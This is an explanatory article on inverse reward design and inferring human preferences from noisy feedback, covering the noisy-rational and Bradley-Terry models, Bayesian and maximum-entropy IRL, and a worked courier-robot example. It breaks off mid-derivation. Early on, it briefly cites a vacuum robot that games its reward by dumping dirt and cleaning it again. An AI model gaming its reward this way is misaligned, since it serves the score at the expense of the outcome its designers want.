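# Inverse reward design and the inference of human preferences from noisy feedback

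## The problem of inferring a reward from what people do

Reward inference is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their behaviour. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and learns which ones collect the most reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. In reward inference, this number is unknown and must be estimated from evidence, such as a person performing the job or picking the better of two attempts. Even a scoring rule that a designer wrote by hand, and got partly wrong, can serve as evidence. People make mistakes in all of these, so the evidence is noisy, and the estimate depends on what one assumes about the mistakes.

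### Why not write the reward, or copy the person?

Some tasks have a well-defined reward. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that played against themselves for that reward overtook the best human players. Driving has no such score. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) points out that it is hard to specify directly how a self-driving car should trade off distance to other cars, the speed limit and getting to the destination. Even a designer with a complete list of what matters would have to weight every item, deciding, for example, exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

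Designers are unlikely to list all their preferences, because the world already satisfies many of them and so they don't come to mind. Reinforcement learning optimises the reward as written and does not account for preferences the designers leave out. Rewarding something they do include can also produce unintended behaviour. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt scores highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, judge that for tasks such as grasping an object safely or keeping a language model polite, it is extremely difficult to write a reward that no unintended behaviour can maximise.

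An alternative is to skip the reward and copy the person. Behaviour cloning collects pairs of situations and actions and uses supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. It needs no reward and no assumption that the person was acting well. For a fixed job in a fixed place, it may be enough.

A cloned rule can fail when the setting changes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a rule is tied to the dynamics of the setting where the person demonstrated, meaning how that setting responded to actions, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics nobody has seen before. In a 2018 experiment described by Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled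 two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but with a reward they had inferred separately from the dynamics, the ant could learn a new, crawling gait.

Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then computed how the same people would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never used.

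Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper gave the field its standard form, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but behaviour in one environment rarely determines a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person does. Rawat and Rust give a subtler example, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under a standard model of choice, this reward reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, but it only restates that behaviour and still depends on the old environment's dynamics. There is no more reason to expect it to transfer to a new environment than to expect this of a policy that copies the behaviour directly.

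The advantage over copying is therefore conditional. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an inferred reward transfers to any dynamics if the evidence comes from at least two experts working under sufficiently different dynamics, while a single expert can be enough for small changes to the original setting. Anyone who infers a reward from one person in one setting and uses it in a very different one is relying on something besides that person's behavior, usually a restriction on the form of the reward.

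### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. There is usually also a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than earlier reward.

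A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A machine or person following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as one complete drive. The reward function assigns a number to each state or trajectory, higher for what the person wants more, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward. Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from a policy or a sample of trajectories.

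A reward function over every possible state would be far too large an object to estimate from a handful of observations, and researchers therefore commonly assume a simple form. They choose some features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory τ, and give each one a weight:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ)

For example, φ₁(τ) might be the minutes a drive took and φ₂(τ) the number of times the car braked hard. The designer supplies the features, so only the d weights have to be estimated, which makes the problem much easier. But if the person cares about something that no feature measures, no amount of evidence will add it to the reward. Some tasks also can't be specified this way, because no reward function of the current state and action picks out exactly the set of acceptable behaviours.

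The true reward is the function that captures what the person wants, and nobody observes it directly. A proxy reward is the function a designer writes down, which may differ from the true reward.

### A courier with two paths

Suppose a courier robot can reach a customer by two paths. Path A takes 2 minutes and crosses one lawn. Path B takes 4 minutes and crosses none. The person who owns the robot dislikes delay and dislikes damage to lawns, and the true reward of a trip is

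R = −(minutes) − g × (lawns crossed)

The features are minutes and lawns, with weights −1 and −g. Fixing the first weight at −1 makes the minute the unit of reward, so g is the number of minutes the owner would give up to spare one lawn. The robot's designer does not know g.

Path A is worth −2 − g, and path B is worth −4 regardless of g. The difference, A minus B, is 2 − g.

| g | Reward of path A | Reward of path B | Better path |
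|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | A, by 1 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | tie |
| 3 | −5 | −4 | B, by 1 |

A designer who thought only of speed would write a proxy reward equal to minus the number of minutes a trip takes. That amounts to setting g to 0, so the robot would cross the lawn on every trip.

Copying the owner's behaviour fails in a different way. Suppose g is 3 and the owner, delivering in person, takes path B. A clone might learn from this to go round lawns. In another town, the short way again takes 2 minutes and crosses one lawn, but the way round takes 7 minutes. The short way is worth −5 and the long way −7, so the owner would cross the lawn, but the clone would go round it. A robot with the right value of g would cross the lawn without new instruction.

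### Bayes' rule for rewards

How should evidence about a person's behaviour change one's view of the reward? Probability theory has a standard answer in Bayes' rule. Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the data, meaning whatever the person did or answered. Then

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before the evidence. P(D | R) is the human model, the probability that a person whose true reward was R would have responded this way. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the candidate after the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To make the posterior probabilities add up to 1, one computes the product for every candidate and divides each product by their total.

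Ramachandran and Amir brought this formulation to IRL in 2007, combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. A distribution is more useful than a single best guess because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. If the posterior for a reward weight stays spread out, the evidence has not determined that weight, and a machine can act cautiously on that point or ask the person about it.

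An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the person sitting there pushes the arm aside. One candidate reward penalizes carrying liquids over electronics, the other gives it no weight, and each has a prior probability of one half. In the model of human behavior, someone who minds would push with probability 0.6, and someone who does not mind would push with probability 0.1, perhaps to clear some space. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a push gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior probability that the person minds is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86.

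If the person is instead a technician checking whether the arm yields to pressure, they would push with probability 0.5 under either hypothesis. The products of prior and likelihood are then equal, and the posterior stays at one half. The push and the prior are the same as before, but under this human model the designer learns nothing about coffee and laptops.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a human model, which is an assumed rule connecting the two. Researchers can test a human model against data in some settings, but they generally can't use behaviour alone to separate what a person wants from how that person errs. Skalse and Abate observe that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms rest on one of three standard models, all of which assume that people act optimally apart from some noise. Real people are more complicated, and Skalse and Abate expect these models to be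 wrong in most situations. How much harm a wrong model does depends on how it is wrong.

The prior is also an assumption, though it causes less trouble when evidence is plentiful and the model of the human is right. More data cannot distinguish between rewards that predict exactly the same responses, so the choice between those always depends on the prior. Methods that don't mention a prior may still contain one. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour by looking for one that separated the expert's policy from the alternatives by a wide margin, and they preferred rewards that are zero in most states. Ramachandran and Amir showed, as Rawat and Rust recount, that this procedure finds the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards.

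### From shopping to robots

The idea of inferring preferences from behaviour is older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' preferences through what they buy, an approach now known as revealed preference, which in its basic form deals with single choices. In control engineering, Kalman posed a related problem in 1964, asking which objective would make a given controller optimal in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 1973 the economist McFadden modelled choices that look random to an observer who cannot see everything that influences the chooser. Rust extended this in 1987 to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next.

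In computer science, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards that make an observed policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one of them. Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give a machine a reward with which it could behave well. The second, practical purpose soon dominated. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down, and modelled the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features.

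This early work learned from demonstrations. Researchers later noticed that many other things people do also depend on what they want. By 2017 several groups were asking people to compare pairs of trajectories, which helps when a person can recognise a good performance but can't give one. The same year Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a designer's proxy reward as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Others inferred rewards from a push on a robot's arm or a press of its off switch. In 2019 Shah and colleagues used the state of a room as a robot finds it. In Milli's example, shoes are lined up by the entrance, so somebody must have wanted them that way. Her thesis treats all of these as choices from a set of options. People may not notice that they are choosing, but they tend to choose options with higher reward.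 Turning a robot off, for example, is a choice between turning it off and doing nothing.

Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of IRL. Comparisons also became a standard part of training language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers, a model learns a reward from their choices, and further training raises the reward of the language model's answers. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

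Economists and computer scientists worked separately for most of this history but arrived at nearly the same model of human behaviour, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person. Economists derived the model from influences on choice that the observer cannot see, while IRL researchers derived it by looking for the most random behaviour that still matches the evidence.

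## The noisy-rational model of human choice

The model that economists and computer scientists both arrived at gives a probability to each thing a person might do. Suppose the person faces n options and option i has reward R(i). Then

P(i) = exp(β R(i)) / [exp(β R(1)) + exp(β R(2)) + … + exp(β R(n))]

The model gives each option a positive score, exp(β × reward), and divides it by the sum of all the scores to get the probability that the person chooses that option. Better options are more likely, but no option has probability zero. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Roboticists usually call this noisy-rational or Boltzmann choice, and economists call it the logit model.

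With only two options the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 where the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. This two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Zermelo gave each competitor a positive "playing strength" γ and set the chance that i beats j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). At β = 1, the logarithm of that strength is the reward. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the probabilities, and comparisons cannot show whether both options are good or both are bad, however many are collected.

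### What β does

At β = 0, every option has a score of exp(0) = 1, so each of n options has probability 1/n and the person's choices carry no information about the reward. At β = 1, an option that is better by one unit of reward is chosen over a single alternative 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by three units is chosen 95 per cent of the time. At β = 5, an option that is better by one unit is chosen 99.3 per cent of the time. As β grows without limit, the person always chooses the best option, and options tied for best are equally likely to be chosen.

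β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were. Imagine one owner for whom a minute's delay costs 1 unit of reward and whose β is 2, and another for whom it costs 2 units and whose β is 1. If the same holds for everything else they care about, they will choose identically. From choices alone, nobody could tell a weak preference that a person acts on carefully from a strong one that a person acts on carelessly. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that researchers therefore commonly set the coefficient to 1 and estimate the weights of the features. He adds that the coefficient still exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular context.

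The ambiguity does not prevent an analyst from estimating trade-offs. In the courier example, if the analyst fixes β at 1 and leaves both weights free, the estimated weights will be −β on minutes and −βg on lawns, where β is the owner's actual coefficient. Dividing the second weight by the first gives g, whatever β was. The example itself avoids the ambiguity by fixing the weight on minutes at −1, which makes β meaningful as a quantity per minute. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when a designer pools evidence from several people or several kinds of feedback, each with its own β, and estimating those values is a separate problem.

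### Learning from the courier's owner

Suppose the designer of the courier robot thinks that g, the number of minutes the owner would give up to spare a lawn, is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Path A is better by one minute if g = 1, and path B is better by one minute if g = 3. With β = 1, an owner with g = 3 chooses B with probability 0.73, and an owner with g = 1 chooses B with probability 0.27. The owner's observed choices are B, B and A, in that order.

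| Owner's choice | Probability if g = 1 | Probability if g = 3 | Posterior probability that g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0.50 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of g = 3 by e (about 2.7), and each choice of A divides them by e. So the choice of A cancels one choice of B, and the order of the three choices doesn't matter.

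The assumed β determines how fast the robot learns. At β = 3, the first choice of B would already raise the probability of g = 3 to 0.95. An infinite β means the owner never errs, so the choice of B would rule out g = 1 and the later choice of A would rule out g = 3, leaving no candidate. A model that allows for error can accommodate both choices, though the rate and pattern of errors it assumes may still be wrong.

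### Where the formula comes from

Luce derived the form of the model in 1959 from an axiom about choice. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) summarises the axiom as requiring that the relative odds of two options stay the same when more options become available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) lists it alongside a second axiom, which requires every option to have a probability above zero.

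Let s be any option, used as a reference, and let v(i) be the odds of choosing i over s when only those two are on offer. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every larger set, so the probability of i is v(i) times the probability of s. The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives P(i) = v(i) / Σ v(j).

Because v(i) is positive, it is always the exponential of some number, and a researcher who defines the reward as that number assumes nothing new. The exponential does add an assumption when the reward already has its own unit. In the courier example, the formula implies that a one-minute difference changes the odds by the same factor whether the trip takes three minutes or three hours, which seems doubtful.

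Economists more often start from random utility, in which the person adds a random amount to the reward of each option and then picks, without error, the option with the highest total. McFadden reports that if the random amounts are independent and share one distribution, the choice probabilities take Luce's form exactly when the chance that an amount falls below y is exp(−e^(−y)). He called this a Weibull distribution, but it is now usually called the Gumbel distribution. The largest of several such totals also has a Gumbel distribution, so a choice among many options reduces to a choice between one option and the best of the rest. The Chicago notes use this property to go from two options to many. A wider spread in the random amounts corresponds to a smaller β.

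The random part can represent error, hidden influences on the choice, or tastes that change from day to day. McFadden points out that a single person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a population with different but fixed tastes, in which each person makes one choice. A designer who pools one answer from each of a thousand people and estimates a low β can't conclude that the people were careless, because they may have disagreed with each other.

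IRL researchers arrived at the noisy-rational model through maximum entropy. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) begin with a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. On average, this person falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many probability distributions have that average, and Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one, to assume as little else as possible. The result is the noisy-rational formula, with exactly one β for each ε. A person with β = 1 choosing between two paths one minute apart loses 0.27 minutes on average, compared with half a minute for someone who picks at random. If ε is larger than random choice would produce, β is negative and the person tends to pick the worse option.

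Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach a slightly more general formula by assuming that thinking is costly. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be dead before it finished. The decision-maker starts with a habit, a probability p₀(i) for each option, and pays a cost for moving away from it. Ortega and Braun choose the probabilities p that maximise

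Σ p(i) R(i) − (1/β) Σ p(i) log [p(i) / p₀(i)]

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the penalty for deliberation, measured by how far p has moved from the habit p₀. The solution is p(i) ∝ p₀(i) exp(β R(i)). If the person has no habit, so that p₀ is equal for all options, this is the usual formula. Otherwise, a person who cannot deliberate at all (β = 0) follows the habit instead of choosing uniformly. A designer who leaves the habit out of the model will mistake it for a preference.

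Each derivation of the formula gets the exponential from an assumption that could have been different, so having several derivations is not strong support for it. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows this for assumptions about the cost of attention. If the cost follows Shannon's entropy, as in earlier work by Matějka and McKay, the logit form results, while other cost functions can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random amounts to rewards. The derivations explain what a user of the formula has to believe about people, but experiments are needed to test whether those beliefs are true.

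### Other ways to be wrong

The oldest alternative is from the psychologist Thurstone, who in 1927 assumed that the random amounts were normally distributed. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ([R(A) − R(B)] / σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. Statisticians call this the probit model. A cruder model assumes that people pick the worse option with a fixed probability, however much worse it is.

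The following table gives the probability of choosing the better of two paths under each model. All three are set to give the same probability when the paths differ by one minute.

| Difference in reward (minutes) | Noisy-rational, β = 1 | Probit | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

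For small differences, the noisy-rational and probit models make almost the same predictions, so it would take a great many choices to tell them apart. A constant error rate is implausible for such differences because it implies that people notice a six-second advantage as reliably as a five-minute one. Many people asked to compare two paths that differ by six seconds would prefer to say they are about equal, which some methods allow.

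Large differences in reward matter more for inference because people sometimes make slips. Suppose an owner with g = 12, who would much rather go round, presses the wrong button and selects path A, losing ten minutes' worth of reward. The probability of this slip is about 1 in 22,000 under the noisy-rational model and about 1 in 3 billion under the probit model. From that single choice, a designer using the noisy-rational model would multiply the odds of g = 1 against g = 12 by about 16,000. If the designer assumed a constant error rate of 5 per cent, the factor would be 19. Under the noisy-rational model, one lapse can therefore outweigh a long run of sensible choices. The model suits a person who finds close calls hard, but it poorly describes someone whose attention occasionally lapses.

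All of these models give each option a single number and let the probability of preferring one to another depend on the two numbers. This excludes circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Fang and colleagues also note that ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes all 45 with 9 free numbers. Having so few numbers to estimate makes it possible to learn from few comparisons, but it also means that the model cannot represent many patterns of preference.

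Bradley-Terry remains the standard basis for the reward models used to train language models, where β is usually absorbed into the reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes it by giving each answer a distribution of quality scores instead of a single number with Gumbel noise of fixed shape. The distribution can be wide for an ambiguous answer or have two peaks where raters disagree. The paper reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4 per cent higher than that of earlier reward models. But it compares systems built on different language models, so the gain may not be due to the treatment of noise alone.

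### Feedback as a choice

The formula applies most obviously to someone picking one of two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues extend it to nearly everything a person does around a robot, and call the result reward-rational choice. To use it, a designer must specify a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is needed because the reward is defined only for trajectories, so an action like a button press has no reward of its own. The probability that the person chooses option c is then proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of ψ(c)).

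| Feedback | What the person could have done | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of the two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Perform any possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Push the robot's arm in any way, by any amount | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the planned trajectory |

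Comparisons and demonstrations differ only in the size of the choice set, but this greatly affects what a choice reveals about the reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this using the error-free version of the model and a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, the comparison rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug is a choice from all possible paths, including those that never reach the goal, so it also rules out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad.

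A physical correction needs a more elaborate grounding. The person pushes the arm at one moment, but the push presumably expresses a wish about the rest of the motion too. Jeon and colleagues therefore spread the push smoothly along the planned trajectory, so that a push away from a laptop becomes a path that bends away from the laptop. The person chose that path over all the paths that other pushes would have produced. In the grid example, all of these paths end at the goal, so the robot can learn about the rug from a correction but not about the goal.

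Switching the robot off is stronger evidence of a high g when stopping it loses the owner more. Suppose the courier robot sets out along path A and the owner switches it off at the edge of the lawn. Letting it continue is worth −2 − g to the owner. If an abandoned delivery is worth −4, the same as path B, the press is equivalent to one choice of B, and at β = 1 it raises the probability of g = 3 from 0.50 to 0.73. If an abandoned delivery is worth −10, the owner would rarely press the switch at either value of g, but a press would be about seven times as likely at g = 3 as at g = 1, so it raises the probability of g = 3 from 0.50 to 0.88.

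Jeon and colleagues consider unobserved choice sets a major concern because the designer may get them wrong. Suppose the owner took path B because a locked gate blocked path A. The real choice set contained only path B, so the choice was uninformative, but a robot that believes both paths were open will infer that the owner cares about lawns. More data of the same kind would make the robot more confident in that conclusion.

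People often have several kinds of feedback available and also choose which kind to use. If an owner could have nudged a robot onto a better path but switched it off instead, this suggests that no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues model this choice in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback with probability proportional to exp(β₀ × the expected reward from using that type), then picks a particular response of that type. β₀ measures how well the person chooses among the types.

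Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with simulated people and a grid containing a goal and some lava. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better response, and a robot that considered the unused option became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and the robot could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. Robots that reasoned this way did better in new environments than robots that ignored the alternatives, and the advantage grew with β₀. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random but the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's beliefs became badly distorted. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping that assumption for people who seem to choose poorly among the types. Real people might also use the off switch simply because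 it is easier than pushing a heavy arm, and the experiment did not account for this difference in effort.

### Options that resemble each other

Luce's axiom fails in a simple case that goes back to a 1960 objection by Debreu. In McFadden's version, people are offered a bicycle or a pony, and half choose each. A second bicycle that differs only in colour is then added. People who wanted a pony still want one, so the pony should keep its half and the bicycles should split the other half. But under the axiom, the odds between the pony and the first bicycle can't change, so each option would get one third, and a sixth of the population would switch from the pony to a bicycle.

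Switching to the probit model does not help if the noise is still independent for each option. McFadden shows that any model that uses only the average value of each option, and ignores how similar the options are, has the same defect. A model can avoid the defect by letting similar options share their noise, so that someone who is unusually keen on bicycles today is keen on both of them. In 1976, such a model was impractical to compute for more than four options.

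Robots have far more than four options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that the problem is normal for trajectories, which form a continuum where almost every path has close neighbours and some have many more than others. In the courier example, suppose there are ten ways to cross the lawn, a hand's breadth apart and equally fast, and still one way round. An owner with g = 3 prefers to go round. At β = 1, the model predicts that this owner would do so 73 per cent of the time with one crossing and 21 per cent of the time with ten.

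Inference also becomes less accurate. If the owner goes round, the model treats this as a choice over ten alternatives, and the probability of g = 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.86 instead of 0.73. If the owner takes one of the crossings, the probability of g = 1 rises only to 0.55. Bobu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the robot learns too much from trajectories with few neighbours and too little from those with many, regardless of what the person wants.

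Their repair, which they call LESS, divides the score of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all available trajectories)

Similarity is a bell-shaped function of the distance between the features of two trajectories, and a bandwidth sets how quickly it falls with distance. The ten crossings each have a total similarity of about 10, so together they count as one option, and the probability of going round returns to 0.73. This has the same form as Ortega and Braun's formula, with a habit that gives less weight to options that have many similar alternatives.

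Bobu and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online, who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the existing one. The noisy-rational model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, and LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the noisy-rational prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is good evidence against the noisy-rational model, but rather weak evidence that LESS is exactly right, because the second group had only 37 people. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

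It is less clear whether the repair improves the inferred reward. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better when the simulated people behaved as that model assumed, so the benefit of LESS depends on how closely real people match its assumptions. Twelve volunteers then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew their true rewards, so the study measured how consistent the estimates were, not how accurate. Estimates can vary because no computer can sum over every path an arm might take, so researchers use a random sample of paths. On a task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent estimates from single demonstrations than the standard model when the samples had 10 to 100 paths, but it had no advantage at 300. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent.

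Comparing two trajectories avoids the crowding problem because the choice set contains only those two. Similarity still matters, though. If similar options share their noise, most of it cancels when a person compares two nearly identical paths, so a one-minute difference should be easier to judge than between two very different paths. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability in both cases. These faults all concern the shape of the noise, and a model that corrected them all could still miss biases that push people's choices consistently in one direction.

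## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

To learn from a demonstration, a designer has to work out how good every other possible trajectory would have been under each candidate reward. That takes planning, since the value of an action depends on what the person can do afterwards. Three methods published between 2000 and 2008 set the pattern for much of the later work. All three require known states, actions and transition probabilities. They differ in how they treat the person's mistakes and in whether they return one reward or a probability distribution over rewards.

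### An expert who never errs

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes in an optimal policy and returns one reward function. In the simplest case the designer knows the expert's action in every state, and the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. Let V be the matching list of values, where the value of a state is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from there on. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, γ the discount factor and I the identity matrix, then

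V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the expert's own action does. With P_a for the transition probabilities of an alternative action a, the condition is

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every state and every a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives this from the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for values. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it cancels and only the next states matter.

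These inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, so linear programming can solve them efficiently, but a wide range of rewards satisfies them. In the courier example, a delivery along path B gives the single inequality g ≥ 2. Used alone, Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the widest margin over the alternatives would set g as high as the designer allowed, because path B's advantage, g − 2, grows with g. With a ceiling of 100 minutes per lawn, a single delivery would lead to an estimate of 100.

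Inconsistent behaviour makes the inference even harder. If the owner takes path B twice and path A once, both paths must be optimal, which is true only when g = 2, so the designer would have to conclude that the owner is exactly indifferent between them. In a larger task, a slightly clumsy demonstration may be optimal only under useless rewards, such as zero everywhere.

### A distribution over rewards

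Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes. Their method takes in a list of observed states and actions, a prior over rewards and a coefficient for the expert's reliability, and it returns a posterior. The human model is the noisy-rational formula, applied to one action at a time:

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is pursuing the reward and not exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. These assumptions let them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions.

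Their printed formula for the posterior treats the denominators as constant, although they change with the reward. In the courier example, path B is worth −4 whatever g is, so the numerator for a choice of B is the same under every candidate. The choice therefore gives information about g only through the denominator, which any implementation of the method should keep.

No formula gives the mean of this posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of candidate rewards. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward at random and computes the ratio of that reward's posterior probability to the current one's. If the ratio is above one, it moves to the neighbour; otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Computing Q* for each new reward takes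 the most computation, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy and plans again only when the new reward makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor, ValueWalk, which samples the action values and computes the reward from them, because this takes much less computation than finding the action values from the reward.

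Ramachandran and Amir proved that, given a posterior over rewards, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. After the choices B, B and A, the courier's designer gave g = 3 a probability of 0.73 and g = 1 a probability of 0.27, so the mean is 2.46 and the robot should go round the lawn. The result applies to the environment in which the expert acted, and it does not account for any wish to avoid rare disasters.

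Ramachandran and Amir tested the method in 2007 on random simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were two programs that acted well but imperfectly, one because it had stopped learning a little early and the other because it looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less value. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether the formula describes human mistakes.

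### Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the noisy-rational formula to entire trajectories. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(τ), the probability of a trajectory in an environment without randomness is

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)), summed over every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced

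Z(w) is the normalising constant, and the weights absorb β. The method takes demonstrated trajectories and their features and returns the weights under which those demonstrations are most probable.

Applying the formula to trajectories gives different predictions from applying it to actions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver first picks between two roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect because routes with the same reward should be equally likely. But if the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, the action model's probabilities resemble the sensible ones for the pony and the two bicycles. Which model is better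 depends on how different the routes seem to the driver.

To find the weights, one starts with a guess and climbs the logarithm of the likelihood. Its slope, or gradient, has a simple form. For a single demonstration the logarithm is w·φ(τ) − log Z(w). The first term changes with w at a rate φ(τ), and the second at a rate equal to the average of the features over all trajectories, weighted by their current probabilities. Over several demonstrations,

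gradient = average features observed − average features expected under w

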